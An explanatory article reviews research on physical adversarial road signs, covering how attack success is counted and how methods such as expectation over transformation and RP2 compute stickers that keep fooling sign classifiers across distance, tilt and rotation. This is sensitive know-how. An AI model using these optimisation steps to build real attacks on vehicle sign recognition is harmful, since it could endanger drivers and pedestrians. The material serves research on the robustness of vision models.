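# Do adversarial road signs still fool a classifier when they are moved, turned or partly covered?

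## What an adversarial sign is and how its success is counted

An adversarial sign is a physical road sign, or a sticker on one, with a pattern computed to make an image-recognition model give a wrong answer. A driver still sees a stop sign, though it may look worn, while the model labels it "Speed Limit 45" or detects no sign at all. Researchers began testing printed adversarial signs with cameras in 2017. Road signs suit this kind of attack partly because anyone can print one. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) gives another reason, which is that cars read signs by camera alone, so a laser scanner can't correct the mistake. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use sign recognition.

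A sign counts as adversarial only if the model classifies it differently from people. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests this with human participants. One type of fake sign, meant to make a model report a stop sign, had the word STOP on it, and 68% of the participants also took it for a stop sign. The paper therefore rejects it as an attack, because most participants made the same mistake as the model. Plain vandalism also falls outside the definition. For example, a bag over a stop sign hides it from everyone, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that using a bag takes far less effort and expertise than a computed pattern.

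### From camera to label

A camera behind the windscreen records a street scene, and the sign fills a small part of the frame. Software finds the sign, draws a box around it, cuts out the box, resizes it to a fixed size and passes it to a neural network. In the sign classifiers that researchers attack most often, that size is 32 by 32 pixels, so the network receives 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel) however large the sign was in the original frame. The network calculates a score for each of its labels and outputs the label with the highest score. One much-used network, LISA-CNN, has 17 labels for American signs.

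A *classifier* takes an image, usually one already cropped to the sign, and gives it one label. A *detector* takes the whole scene, finds the objects in it and labels each one. The difference matters a good deal for a moving sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the work behind the best-known stop-sign stickers, attacked classifiers and controlled the cropping by hand, so the computed pattern was always in nearly the same place in the input. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that no car has its images cropped this way. A detector's boxes are slightly off the object, by a different amount each time. Its input is also finer. YOLO, a common detector, divided a 448-by-448 image into a 7-by-7 grid, which gives each grid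 cell 64 by 64 pixels.

The 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists several physical patterns that fooled a detector, although Lu and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that there was no evidence of any. One of these patterns came from Lu's own group and needed large, visible changes to the sign. The point about boxes is still true, so a result on a classifier cannot be assumed to hold for a detector without a new test.

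How firmly a model holds to its answer depends on the *margin*, the gap between the score of the top label and the score of the next:

margin = (highest score) − (second-highest score)

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define the margin as the gap between the two highest raw scores. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) instead subtracts the highest other score from the true label's score, so the margin is negative when the classifier is wrong. Papers on signs mostly report confidences, which add up to 1 across all labels, but the margin can be calculated from them because the gap between two raw scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their confidences. For example, Eykholt and colleagues printed a pattern over the arrow of a Right Turn sign. From 5 feet away and 15° to the side, the classifier gave Yield 0.20 and Stop 0.18,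 a margin of about 0.1, so a slight change of view could swap the two. From 15 feet at the same angle, it gave Stop 0.52 and Right Turn 0.08, a margin of about 1.9.

Ngnawé and colleagues call the smallest change to a picture that flips its label the input margin. Computing it exactly for a deep network is not feasible, and the margin between scores does not measure it directly. In most of the models they tested, all specially trained to resist attacks, the two margins rose and fell together (a rank correlation of up to 0.86). This relationship is not guaranteed in an ordinary classifier, where a small, well-chosen change may flip even a confident label.

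### The names of the attacks

A *patch* is a small computed pattern that is printed and stuck on or near an object. In a *poster attack*, the printed pattern covers the whole face of the sign. A poster gives the attacker more surface to use, but a patch is easier to put on a sign already by the road.

A *targeted* attack aims at one chosen wrong label and an *untargeted* attack at any wrong label, so the same photographs can give very different success rates for the two. For example, Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a Right Turn sign as Stop. It did so from 11 of 15 camera positions, a targeted success rate of 73%. From the other four, it labelled the sign Yield or Added Lane. All 15 labels were wrong, so the untargeted success rate was 100%.

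Attacks on detectors have two further aims. A *hiding attack* makes the system miss a real sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it report a sign that is not there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses these names, while *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls much the same attacks "disappearance" and "creation".

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the target model, including its internal values, and computes the pattern directly on it. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the pattern on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. (*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) classifies transfer attacks as "grey-box"; other authors call them black-box.) Manufacturers do not publish the models in their cars, so Wang and colleagues had to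 use transfer attacks to test commercial vehicles. Most of the high success rates in the academic literature come from white-box attacks.

### Counting success

The *attack success rate* used here follows Eykholt and colleagues. The experimenter photographs the altered sign from a set of positions, photographs an unaltered ("clean") sign from the same positions, and computes:

attack success rate = (views with a correct clean reading *and* the intended error on the altered sign) ÷ (views with a correct clean reading)

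If the model classifies the clean sign correctly in 18 of 20 views, and makes the intended error on the altered sign in 12 of those 18, the success rate is 12 ÷ 18, or 67%. The rate leaves out the other two views because the model got even the clean sign wrong in them, so an error on the altered sign would not show that the pattern caused it.

When the model misreads the clean sign in only two of 20 views, the correction is small. It is much larger if the camera is so far back that the model misreads the clean sign in 10 of the 20 views. A blank piece of paper stuck to the sign, with no effect on the model, would then score 50% as an untargeted attack if the clean photographs were ignored. The formula gives it 0 out of 10 because it counts only the views in which the model read the clean sign correctly. This matters in practice because models do misread some ordinary stop signs, and are likely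 to when the sign is far away, blurred or steeply tilted. In the tests by Eykholt and colleagues, the classifier read every clean stop sign correctly, so the correction excluded no views.

Other papers use the same name but count differently. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, divide by all images of the altered sign, though they also filmed an unaltered sign for comparison. Zhao and colleagues divide by all frames of a video. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) counts a success only if the clean sign was read correctly, but divides by all frames. *DARTS* (2018), in its drive-by tests, divides by the frames in which the system detected a sign. To see the effect, suppose that in the same 20 views the altered sign also produced the intended error in the two views where the clean sign failed (14 errors in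 all), and that the system detected the altered sign in only 16 views.

| What the count divides by | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Views with a correct clean reading | Eykholt and colleagues | 12 ÷ 18 = 67% |
| All views, with successes limited to those read correctly when clean | *The Fluorescent Veil* | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| All views, with no clean condition | Pavlitska and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
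| Views in which the system detected a sign | *DARTS* | 14 ÷ 16 = 88% |

One set of images thus gives anything from 60% to 88%. Differences of that size between two papers may come from the arithmetic alone.

A low success rate can also be misleading. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner warn that a targeted success rate of zero does not measure accuracy, because the model may have misread every image as a label other than the one the attacker wanted. Small samples make the rate uncertain. If the 18 views in the example were independent draws, 12 successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 84%. In a test with 15 positions, a single photograph changes the rate by almost seven percentage points.

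### What movement does to the image

A moving or handheld sign varies in eight ways that matter here: distance, tilt, in-plane rotation, framing, blur, bending, light and occlusion. The crop-and-resize step undoes only some of these changes.

*Distance* makes the sign smaller in the image. A sign that is 160 pixels wide at 5 feet is 20 pixels wide at 40 feet, and resizing it to the standard input size doesn't restore the fine detail of the pattern. *Tilt* means turning the sign away from the camera, which makes it look narrower or shorter. It keeps about 87% of its width at 30° and half at 60°. Cropping the sign tightly and stretching the crop to a square removes most of this narrowing or shortening, as well as the difference in size, so Lu and colleagues doubted that the early classifier tests had shown much about angle or distance.

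*In-plane rotation* turns the sign like a steering wheel while it still faces the camera. The box stays upright, so resizing doesn't straighten the sign. This rotation is common when someone holds the sign but rare when it is bolted to a post. *Framing* is the position of the sign inside the box. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced their careful crops with partly random ones, the targeted success of their abstract-art stickers averaged 70% on LISA-CNN, compared with 100% in the stationary tests with careful crops.

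*Blur*, from motion or poor focus, mixes neighbouring pixels and removes the finest parts of a pattern first. *Bending* a paper or card pattern shifts some parts relative to others in a way that no single stretch or rotation can undo. Eykholt and colleagues, who worked with road signs, list distance, angle, light, weather and debris among the conditions a pattern must withstand, but not bending. Changes in *light* alter brightness and colour, and glare can erase a region. Zhao and colleagues blame reflections for the rapid decline of their appearing attack beyond 15 metres on a sunny day. *Occlusion*, when a hand or another object covers part of the sign or patch, removes some of the pattern and puts something new in its place.

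These changes happen together. Someone who waves a printed sign at a webcam changes its distance, tilt, rotation and blur within a second, while their fingers cover one edge. The natural unit to count is therefore a *view*, which is one combination of distance, angle, lighting and framing. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which views it includes.

### A photograph, a video and a vehicle

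"The sign fools the system" can mean that the system misclassifies the sign in one photograph, that it does so in most frames of a video, or that the sign changes what a vehicle does. Evidence for one of these is often presented as if it also proved the others.

A single photograph shows only that an error is possible from one position. Some results don't show even that, because the experimenter altered an image file and never printed it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for instance, reports success rates of 89% and 92% on two classifiers, measured on digital images. Success on a digital image may not carry over to a printed sign. In one test, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner computed a pattern that left a digital stop sign looking much like the original, yet a classifier read it as a speed limit with 99.99% confidence. When they printed the sign, pinned it to a white wall and moved a camera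 towards it, the attack failed in every frame.

In a video, the pattern has to work across many views. Zhao and colleagues say that a practical attack on a detector should work on most frames, if not all. Eykholt and colleagues reasoned that a car would classify only some of the frames and take a majority vote, so they sampled every tenth frame. An average over frames does not show when the errors occur. A rate of 60% may mean scattered errors throughout the approach, or an unbroken run of errors while the sign is far away and none once it is close.

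The vehicle's behaviour also depends on software that frame counts don't measure. In tests on commercial cars, Wang and colleagues found that many systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that causes errors in half the frames can therefore fail completely if it is meant to hide a sign, but succeed completely if it is meant to make one appear. They judged success by the sign shown on the car's display, not by whether the car braked. A car that misses a stop sign will not necessarily drive straight through the junction. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that designers must in any case build control systems that remain safe when a sign has blown over or was never put up.

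## How a pattern is computed so that it survives movement

The earliest methods compute an adversarial pattern for a single image file. They use the model's *gradient* to find which direction to shift each pixel to increase the model's error, then shift it slightly that way. The calculation doesn't account for a camera, so the pattern may depend on an exact arrangement of pixels that printing and photographing disturb.

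### Printed pictures and a still camera

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much of the effect survives being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and passed the photographs to Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They hardly moved the camera and pointed it roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light. Their software used codes in the corners of each page to flatten the photograph and cut out each picture at its original size, which removed most of the remaining differences in distance and tilt.

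They compared three ways of computing the pattern. The *fast method* changes every pixel once, by the same amount. The *basic iterative method* takes many steps of one brightness level each and recalculates the gradient after every step. The *least-likely class method* also takes many small steps, but aims for the label the model scored lowest. Among the altered pictures that fooled the model as files, they measured the share that it read correctly after they were printed and photographed, called the *destruction rate*. The table gives their results for 102 randomly chosen pictures per method, with no pixel changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

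| Method | Altered files read correctly | Photographs of them read correctly | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely class method fooled the model on almost every file, but it lost most of its effect once the pictures were printed and photographed. The model read 71% of the clean photographs correctly in the same test, so the 60% is not far from normal. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on finer adjustments, which the camera is more likely to destroy. A second test, limited to pictures whose altered files had fooled the model with at least 80% confidence, supports this. The destruction rate rose for both iterative methods, from 40% to 60% and from 72% to 88%, so high confidence on a file is a poor predictor of whether the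 picture will still fool the model when photographed.

They also applied changes one at a time in software. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the patterns from the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods.

### The argument that movement destroys the effect

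In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, the earlier of their two 2017 papers, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested patterns at different camera distances. They photographed stop signs from a car and computed patterns for 100 of the photographs against the YOLO detector. They used the fast method, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS, which searches for a small change that makes the detector err. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-size sign seen from a few metres away. For the fast and iterative methods they allowed changes of up to 51 brightness levels, about three times the limit in the table above, because the failure of a strong attack would be more informative.

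At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the clean printed signs but only 29% of those altered by the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the pattern had almost no effect. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%. The comparison at 1.5 metres is fairly weak evidence, since the detector also missed 72 of the 100 clean signs.

As a check, Lu and colleagues also computed patterns against a sign classifier, using 30 of their photographs, and tested the printed signs with the same YOLO detector. At 0.5 metres the detector found 67% of the clean signs and 47% of those altered by the fast method. At 1.5 metres the figures were 30% and 7%, so the attack was relatively stronger from farther away. They attribute this to the classifier attack's coarser patterns, which a camera can still pick up at a distance. They therefore claim that a pattern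 works best at one particular distance and loses its effect at others.

Lu and colleagues then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and the detector running at two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and got the rest right, an error they attributed to low resolution and the detector's ordinary error rate. In the laboratory, with the camera about 20 centimetres from a poster, the detector consistently labelled the altered sign "toilet" from one angle but read it correctly from all the others. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over its recent frames, because a sign that fools the detector only within a narrow range of distances and angles would be read correctly in most of them.

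The researchers partly acknowledge the experiment's limits. Their attack on the YOLO detector tried to push every number in its output towards zero, including the coordinates of the boxes, and they write that much of this effort went into irrelevant numbers. A more important limit is that they computed each pattern for a single fixed image. The tests therefore show that patterns made without regard to movement usually don't survive it, but not that it is impossible to compute one that does. The researchers end the paper by asking whether it is possible.

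### The reply

An answer appeared within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. Anish Athalye, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Quartz that his team first reproduced the failure, "in a sense", and then looked for a way around it.

In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary patterns are fragile. A classifier labelled his altered photograph of a tabby cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the photograph by a factor of 1.002, which adds little more than half a pixel to a picture 300 pixels wide, restored the correct label. He then computed a different pattern while rescaling the picture at random, and this one fooled the classifier at every scale he had chosen.

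Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, compared three ways of making Inception v3 classify a picture of a cat as an oil filter at every zoom from 1× to 5×. A pattern computed only for the original size worked only at that size. One computed for five fixed zooms (1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×) worked at those zooms but not between them. One computed with zooms drawn at random from the whole range worked throughout it. A pattern computed from photographs of a sign taken at a few set positions may likewise fail at the positions in between.

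A later version of the paper, by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, applied the method to solid objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball meant to be labeled an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
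|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as a rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball, as an espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. The turtle was often labelled a "revolver" or a "holster", and the baseball "coffee" or a "bakery". The viewpoints were not a random sample, as the later version of the paper points out, so the counts describe only these photographs. Still, they answer the question that Lu and colleagues had left open, at least for a white-box attack on a classifier, because the turtle was misclassified without a carefully chosen angle.

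### Expectation over transformation, step by step

Athalye and Sutskever called their method *expectation over transformation* (EOT). "Expectation" is the mathematical word for an average over random draws, and a "transformation" is anything that happens to the pattern between the computer and the model, such as a rotation, a change of size or a darker sky. For a printed sign, the calculation goes like this:

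1. Start with a pattern, for instance the clean sign or random colours.
2. Draw a set of random views. One might rotate the sign by 12°, shrink it by 5% and darken it slightly, while the next rotates it by 8° the other way and brightens it.
3. Apply each view to the current pattern in software.
4. Pass each resulting image to the model and take the logarithm of its confidence in the target label.
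5. Average these logarithms over all the views in the set.
6. Use the gradient to find how each pixel of the pattern should change to raise the average.
7. Change the pattern by a small step, and cut back any pixel that has moved further from the original than the attacker allows.
8. Draw a *new* set of views and repeat from step 3 until the average stops improving.

As a formula, the attacker looks for the pattern x′ that solves:

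maximise over x′: average over views t of log P(target label | t(x′)), with no pixel of x′ further than ε from the original

Here t(x′) is the pattern as it appears in view t, P is the model's confidence and ε is the largest change allowed. Step 6 is possible because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can calculate the gradient for each view separately and then average the results.

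Averaging also suggests why the finished pattern tends to survive movement. Suppose brightening one pixel helps the attack when the sign is upright but hurts it when the sign is rotated by 10°. The two gradients largely cancel, so the pixel's brightness barely changes. When a change helps in both views, the gradients reinforce each other. Over many rounds, fine detail that works only in one exact alignment therefore tends to disappear, while features that work in most views remain.

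For a patch, the attacker usually averages over background images as well, so that the patch doesn't depend on one scene. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) writes this as an average over images and views, and adds a function that places the transformed patch in the image. For a solid object, the view includes a full 3D rendering of the object.

The average can also include colour errors. The colours of the 3D prints came out noticeably wrong, so Athalye and his later co-authors randomly varied the strength of each colour between 0.7 and 1.3 times its intended value, and the overall brightness from half to double. With these crude approximations, the pattern still worked after real printing and under very different lighting, although they think a more accurate printer or a better model of its colours would have allowed a fainter pattern.

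EOT is still widely used. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a paper on attacking face recognition, calls it the standard pipeline for physical attacks. *AdvScene* (2026) describes it as common practice for patches, along with extra terms that keep a patch smooth and printable.

### The RP2 objective

Eykholt and colleagues worked on the same problem at about the same time. Their method, *Robust Physical Perturbations* (RP2), produced the stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". It also averages over views, but it adds terms for printing and for the shape of the stickers, and part of the average comes from photographs of real signs. The attacker looks for the pattern δ that solves:

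minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* )

**The mask, M.** The mask is a grid the size of the classifier's input, with a 1 wherever the pattern may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the pattern by the mask wipes out every change outside the permitted area. This keeps the pattern off the background, which an attacker cannot control and which differs from one position to the next. The attacker can also shape the mask to look like graffiti. (Where on the sign it works best is a separate matter.)

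The **size penalty**, λ‖M·δ‖, is the overall size of the change multiplied by λ, a number that the attacker chooses. A small λ allows strong colours, and raising λ makes the pattern fainter. Eykholt and colleagues raised it for their Right Turn sign because they wanted subtle changes to the arrow. However, a change too small for the camera to record cannot affect the model.

Printers cannot reproduce every colour, so RP2 uses a *non-printability score* (NPS), taken from earlier work on adversarial spectacle frames. For each colour in the pattern, the distances to every colour on a list of printable colours are multiplied together. The score is the sum of these products. A colour on the list adds nothing to the score, because one of its distances is zero. For a printer with only three shades of grey, at 0, 0.5 and 1, a grey of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0 × 0.5 = 0, while a grey of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.2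 × 0.7 = 0.042. Minimising the score therefore tends to move the pattern towards printable colours. Athalye and his co-authors instead used EOT to find a pattern that still works when the colours come out wrong.

In the average loss, each xᵢ is an image of the sign, f is the classifier and y\* is the target label. The *loss* J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, J is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target label, so minimising it is the same as maximising the logarithm in EOT.

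The sign appears at a different size and angle in each image, so the alignment function, Tᵢ, transforms the pattern in the same way as the sign. If the sign in a photograph is rotated by 10°, the function rotates the pattern by 10° before the software adds it. Without this step, the software would paste the pattern flat over a tilted sign, which no real sticker could imitate.

To get the images xᵢ, Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs from various distances and angles and in different light, then made further variations in software by cropping at random, changing the brightness and applying spatial changes. They included real photographs because physical effects are hard to model, and they thought synthetic changes alone could miss some of them. For instance, darkening an image in software does not reproduce how a reflective sign returns light at an angle.

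The later version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* objects that this solution requires the attacker to take and prepare many photographs for every new object, which may be expensive or even impossible. It adds that the approach doesn't carry over easily to solid objects, where no simple rule connects the surface pattern to the image. The 3D-printed turtle is good evidence that simulation alone can be enough. But the two groups tested their methods on different objects, so this doesn't settle which method is better for road signs.

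### Why a good average can hide a bad view

EOT and RP2 both improve an average across views, which can be high even if the attack fails in some of them. The following invented numbers give the classifier's confidence in the target label for three patterns, each tested in three views.

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Plain average | Average logarithm | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
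| A | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | −1.77 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.43 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 | −1.03 | 0.05 |

Pattern A resembles one computed for a single photograph. It would look impressive in a picture taken from view 1, but it has the worst average of the three patterns by both measures.

B and C have the same plain average, but B succeeds in all three views, because a label with more than half of the confidence must be the top label, while C almost certainly fails in view 3. B has the higher average logarithm. The logarithm of a confidence is 0 when the confidence is 1 and falls without limit as the confidence approaches 0, so one very bad view lowers the average a lot. A small gain in confidence near 0.05 also raises the average logarithm 19 times as much as the same gain near 0.95, so the calculation puts more weight on improving views with low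 confidence.

*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* uses the plain confidence instead of its logarithm in the patch version of the objective, and B and C would tie on that measure.

The logarithm reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose there are 20 views instead of three. One pattern reaches 0.65 in every view, which gives an average logarithm of −0.43. Another reaches 0.95 in 19 views and only 0.05 in the last. Its average logarithm is −0.20, so training selects it even though it fails in one view. The confidence in that view would have to fall to about 0.0005 before the two patterns scored the same. With more views in the average, each one counts for less, so a pattern can score well despite failing in a few of them.

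An attacker who needs a pattern to work in every view can optimise it for the views where it works worst. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; not the group that tested commercial cars) does this by sorting the changes into categories, such as rotation and lighting, and giving each category an adjustable weight. The calculation alternates between improving the pattern and moving weight towards the categories where the attack is doing worst. Without a constraint, it would put all the weight on one category at a time and become unstable, so the method adds a penalty for moving too far from equal weights. If the penalty is very large, the result is the ordinary average, and if it is zero, the result is the pure worst case.

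On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this version did 9.39% better on average than EOT with equal weights. The test was entirely digital, without a printer or a camera. The method still averages *within* each category, so a pattern can do well on rotation overall but fail at one angle.

Whether the difference matters depends on the attacker's aim. A pattern that fools the classifier in most frames of a video may be enough to win a majority vote over those frames, but not to hide a sign from a car that keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it.

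### Views outside the sampled range

Athalye and his later co-authors state that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the range the attacker chose. For flat pictures, they sampled rotations of up to 22.5° either way and sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original. For 3D objects, they allowed any rotation, but the camera's distance in the simulation varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units.

*The Outline of Deception* still uses narrow ranges, sampling rotations of up to 15° either way, sizes from 0.9 to 1.1 times the original and brightness from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original. The narrow size range may matter little if the classifier receives cropped and resized signs. The rotation limit is more serious for a handheld sign, which a person can easily turn past 15°.

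Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured what happens when a patch is turned beyond the range of rotations used to compute it. They computed patches against ResNet-50, a common classifier, and inserted them into digital images at every in-plane rotation. They sorted their 15 target labels into three groups of five, from easiest to hardest to produce. For the easy and middle groups, patches computed without rotation succeeded almost every time when upright, but stopped working as soon as they were turned. For the easy group, the success rate averaged over the full circle was 8%. It rose to 81% when the calculation included all rotations.

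Computing a pattern to work across more views can make it less effective in each one. In the middle group, patches computed for all rotations succeeded about 40–80% of the time at every angle, while patches computed only for the upright position succeeded close to 100% of the time when upright. An attacker who knows that the sign will stay upright on its post may therefore do better with a narrow range. But Lennon and colleagues found that a wider range generally worked better over the full set of views. They contrast this with the results of *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, which studied the same trade-off for flat transformations.

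For the hardest labels, average success stayed between 1% and 4%, whatever range of rotations the calculation included. EOT can only find a pattern that works across the chosen views if one exists, and there may be none if the target label is difficult or the permitted change is too small. The later version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* gives an extreme case in which the "view" replaces every pixel with a random value, so nothing of the pattern reaches the model and averaging cannot help.

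## Distance, tilt and rotation

The size of a sign in a photograph follows from a short formula:

apparent width in pixels = focal length × real width × cos(tilt) ÷ distance

The focal length, given here in pixels, measures how much the camera magnifies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 76-centimetre stop sign appears about 249 pixels wide at 10 feet and 62 pixels wide at 40 feet. Tilting the sign by 60° halves each width.

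| Distance | Facing the camera | Tilted 30° | Tilted 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 499 | 432 | 249 |
| 10 feet | 249 | 216 | 125 |
| 20 feet | 125 | 108 | 62 |
| 40 feet | 62 | 54 | 31 |
| 250 feet | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Doubling the camera's distance from a sign halves the width of the pattern's details in the image. A sticker 10 centimetres wide spans about 66 pixels at 5 feet, 8 at 40 feet and just over one at 250 feet.

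The formula treats every part of the sign as equally far away, but at close range this is only roughly true. When a sign 5 feet (1.5 metres) away turns by 60°, its near edge is about 1.2 metres from the camera and its far edge about 1.9 metres, so the near edge looks about 55% taller than the far edge. Stretching the crop to a square widens the sign again but doesn't remove this taper. At 40 feet and the same angle, the edges differ in apparent height by only about 6%.

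In-plane rotation does not appear in the formula because the sign keeps its full size, but it does move everything on the sign. A 20° rotation moves a point on the sign's edge by about 35% of the distance from the centre to the edge. A 20° tilt moves a point on the left or right edge by only 6%, and the tilt has to reach about 49° to move it as far as the 20° rotation does. Cropping and stretching also undo most of the effect of a tilt, but none of the effect of a rotation. On geometry alone, in-plane rotation should do more damage per degree than tilt.

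On a straight road, distance and tilt are linked. If a sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path and faces straight down the road, its tilt reaches 15° when the car is 11 metres away, 45° at 3 metres and 60° only in the last 1.7 metres. The sign is therefore already large in the image by the time it is steeply tilted. A person holding a sign can make it both distant and steeply tilted.

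### RP2 at fifteen positions

In their stationary tests, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each altered sign from 15 positions. They used tilts of 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° at 5 feet; 0°, 15° and 30° at 10 feet; 0° and 15° at 15 and 20 feet; and only 0°, or straight ahead, at 25, 30 and 40 feet. These positions match a car's approach fairly well, but they leave out signs that are both distant and steeply tilted.

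The researchers attacked two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN was 91% accurate on its test images. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs but with American stop signs in place of the German ones, was 95.7% accurate. The table gives the number of positions from which each pattern produced the label the researchers intended.

| Pattern | Classifier | Intended label | Positions where it worked | Positions where it did not |
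|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster of a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 | None |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 | None |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 | 5 feet at 0°, 15°, 45° and 60°; 10 feet at 30° |
| Poster with a faded arrow on a Right Turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 | 5 feet at 15° and 60°; 10 feet at 30°; 40 feet at 0° |
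| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 | 5 feet at 45°; 10 feet at 15°; 15 feet at 15° |

The graffiti stickers, which imitated the words "LOVE" and "HATE", worked from all seven positions at 15 feet or more. They failed at five closer positions, and at four of those the classifier correctly labeled the sign "Stop". Eykholt and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the sticker regions may have lowered the success rate.

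A perfect score can also include narrow wins. With the abstract-art stickers viewed from straight ahead, LISA-CNN classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" with a confidence of 0.64 to 0.79. At 5 feet and 45°, that confidence fell to 0.37, against 0.31 for "Stop". Confidence was generally higher for the poster, averaging about 0.81 with a low of 0.57 at 5 feet and 30°.

The failures on GTSRB-CNN are harder to explain. At a 15° tilt, the classifier classified the sign as "Stop" from 10 feet (confidence 0.75) and 15 feet (0.90), but the stickers worked from 5 feet (0.94) and 20 feet (0.97). At 10 feet, the stickers also worked from straight ahead, where the output was "Speed Limit 80" (0.98), and at a 30° tilt (0.77).

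A 15° tilt narrows a sign by only 3%, so the loss of width can't be the whole reason. The crop may have been slightly different, or the light, which the researchers did not control, may have changed. One result for each position isn't enough to tell. But the successes and failures were not separated by a single cutoff angle, so a test that samples only a few views can miss a failure between two successes, or the reverse. Distance had a similar effect on a sticker that made Inception v3 label a microwave oven as a phone, which failed at 15 feet and worked again at 20.

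For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a phone in a car and started recording about 250 feet from the sign. They drove towards it on a straight track at up to 20 miles per hour, then cropped the sign from every tenth frame. LISA-CNN classified the clean sign correctly in every sampled frame. It classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every sampled frame with the poster and in 84.8% of them with the abstract-art stickers. The stickers made for GTSRB-CNN succeeded in 87.5% of frames. Sampling every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

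At a steady speed, the car spends about five-sixths of such a drive more than 40 feet from the sign, farther than any of the stationary positions, so the videos mainly test long distances and small tilts. At 20 miles per hour, the approach takes under nine seconds. At 30 frames per second, that would give only about 26 sampled frames, so each frame could change the success rate by almost four percentage points.

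All these results come from carefully cropped images. When the crops were partly random, the abstract-art stickers' targeted success fell from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN, a drop similar to the one on LISA-CNN. Untargeted success with these crops was 100% on GTSRB-CNN and 90% on LISA-CNN. Poor cropping therefore mostly changed which wrong label the classifier gave. The researchers give no result for clean signs cropped in the same way, so some of those errors may come from the cropping alone.

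### Simulated patches at every angle

A simulation can test far more angles than a person with a camera. Lennon and colleagues summarised each set of their digital tests on ResNet-50 with a measure called *mean Attack Success over Transformations* (mAST):

mAST = average over target labels c of [ 1 ÷ (β − α) × ∫ S_c(φ) dφ, from φ = α to φ = β ]

Here φ is the tilt, in-plane rotation or distance, α and β are the ends of the tested range, and S_c(φ) is the success rate of the patch for label c at that value. Dividing the integral by the length of the range gives the average success rate over that range. A score of 1 means every patch worked in every view.

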